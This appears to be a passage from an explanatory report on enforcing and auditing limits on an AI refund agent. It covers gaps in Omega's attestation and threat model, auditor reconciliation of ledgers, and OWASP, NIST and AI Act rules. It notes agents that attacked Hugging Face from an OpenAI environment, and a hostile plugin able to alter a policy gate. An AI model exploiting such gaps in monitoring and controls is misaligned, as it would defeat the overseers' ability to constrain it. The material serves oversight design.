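Suppose an employee at the shop sets the refund limit to 12,000 euros by mistake. Omega measures the policy and signs its digest, and every check confirms that the correct software enforced that policy. Attestation would reveal a secret change to the limit after the shop approved it, but not a mistake in the approved limit itself.

Small errors can have the same effect. An example policy in the Omega paper is meant to stop an agent from buying an item twice. It permits the function `buy_item` but, as printed, counts calls to `but_item`. No such function exists, so the count would stay at zero and the limit would never apply. The version used in the tests was presumably correct, since it blocked the attacks, but hardware attestation would have succeeded with either version.

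Attestation can confirm that the expected code is running, but not that the code is free of flaws an attacker could exploit. Omega's monitor is meant to be small, but the prototype's platform consists of a Linux kernel and a Python program. This falls far short of Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the enforcing mechanism completely.

Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks on the hardware, side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from things like timing or memory use), and attacks that only stop the service. Excluding physical attacks matters because the main opponent in Omega's design is the cloud operator, who houses the machines. Bodea and colleagues also assume that a component behaves as expected once Omega has measured it, so they don't defend against someone who takes it over later.

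The payments service and any model the shop uses over the internet are also outside the protected machine. The shop therefore still needs the payments service's list of refunds, and it could include the model in the combined identity only if the model's provider offered its own attestation.

### What an outside auditor needs

An outsider who can read only public statements can check very little. The TechRadar article tried to apply the sandbox taxonomy to the OpenAI environment from which agents had attacked Hugging Face. The public account called the environment "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism, and it didn't cover resource limits or files. It allowed rough guesses about the network, credentials and control over actions, but no outsider could have given most layers a firm score.

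An auditor first needs something that the shop can't change, such as a series of ledger checkpoints that a witness has signed and the auditor or the bank holds. The auditor should get the public keys for verifying the checkpoints from the keys' owners. If the shop supplies the checkpoints, the keys and the ledger, a dishonest shop can make all of them agree.

Looking up each ledger entry at the payments service can expose false entries but not missing ones. To check that the ledger is complete, the auditor also has to start with the service's list of refunds and look for each one in the ledger.

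Random sampling is good at catching common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 1% of the shop's 50,000 yearly refunds have no entry, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if a thief made ten refunds with a stolen token, a sample of that size has only about a 6% chance of including any of them. A computer should therefore compare the two lists in full, and the auditor can examine a sample for questions that need judgement, such as whether the customer was owed the money.

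Finally, the auditor needs access to the system. Documents may describe a gate that refuses 121 euros without approval, but she has to request such a refund to find out whether it does. She should also be able to remove the policy file and disconnect the ledger to see how the gate responds, preferably on a copy with a test account at the payments service. To check that the copy matches the live gate, she can compute the digests of the code and policy she tested and compare them with an attestation from the live machine. She needs both checks because the tests show how a version behaves and the attestation shows that it is in use.

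The auditor's independence depends on her access to data as well as on who pays her. The investigators at OpenAI took no payment from the company, but they could work only with the data it was able to supply. A contract can help by giving the auditor a right to the records and to the payments service's list before any dispute begins. The payments service should send her the list directly, so that the shop cannot edit it first.

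Audits are also slow. The TechRadar article compares agents to nuclear power, where automatic controls at the reactor act first, operators on site come second, and a central body mainly audits both. An auditor who visits once a year may learn that the gate was faulty in March too late to stop any refund it wrongly allowed.

### Separation and records in standards and law

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard contains the most specific requirements for agents. Its chapter *0x10 C09 Orchestration and Agentic Action* groups them by level, with level 1 the most basic. NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, is older and more general. The EU's AI Act is the only law among the three.

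| Requirement | What it demands | Separation or records? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP 9.6.1 (level 1) | The runtime enforces detailed policies on which tools an agent may call and with which values, and blocks violations | Separation from the model, but not from the runtime |
| OWASP 9.6.2 (level 2) | The runtime passes on tamper-protected details of the user, session and permissions, and enforces them at every later call without using the user's credentials | Separation between the user's credentials and the agent |
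| OWASP 9.6.3 (level 2) | The system checks authorisation again on every call, using current information | Neither: it demands a check on every call, wherever the check runs |
| NIST AC-5 | The organisation identifies duties that different people must perform, and sets access rights to match | Separation between people |
| NIST AU-9 | The organisation protects audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion | Protected records |
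| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems can automatically log events over their lifetime | Records only |

Jing cites OWASP's rule against leaving access decisions to the model as 9.5.3 of version 1.0, but the chapter has similar wording at 9.6.4, so a contract should quote the rule's text as well as its number. A system can follow all these rules and still run its gate inside the runtime, where a hostile plugin could change it. Some current products don't meet 9.6.2. Azure SRE Agent, for example, apparently doesn't, because it can carry out an approved action with the user's own credentials.

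AC-5 was written for people, and a shop can satisfy it by giving two employees different roles while one agent prepares and approves every refund. For AC-5 to help with agents, the shop has to list "proposing refunds" and "approving refunds" as duties to separate, and apply the access rights to software accounts too. AU-9 protects records against unauthorised changes, but the shop decides who is authorised, so the control can keep an intruder or a curious employee away from the ledger without protecting the bank from the shop. An optional addition to AU-9 requires storage on a physically separate system, which helps against a compromised runtime but still leaves the shop in charge.

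The AI Act's logging duty doesn't specify which component must write the log or require that later changes be detectable. A text file written by the runtime could meet it. Articles 19 and 26 generally require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An agent that refunds overcharges probably belongs to neither group. If the shop's bank wants a separate gate, witnessed checkpoints or a right to audit, it will have to ask for them in its contract.
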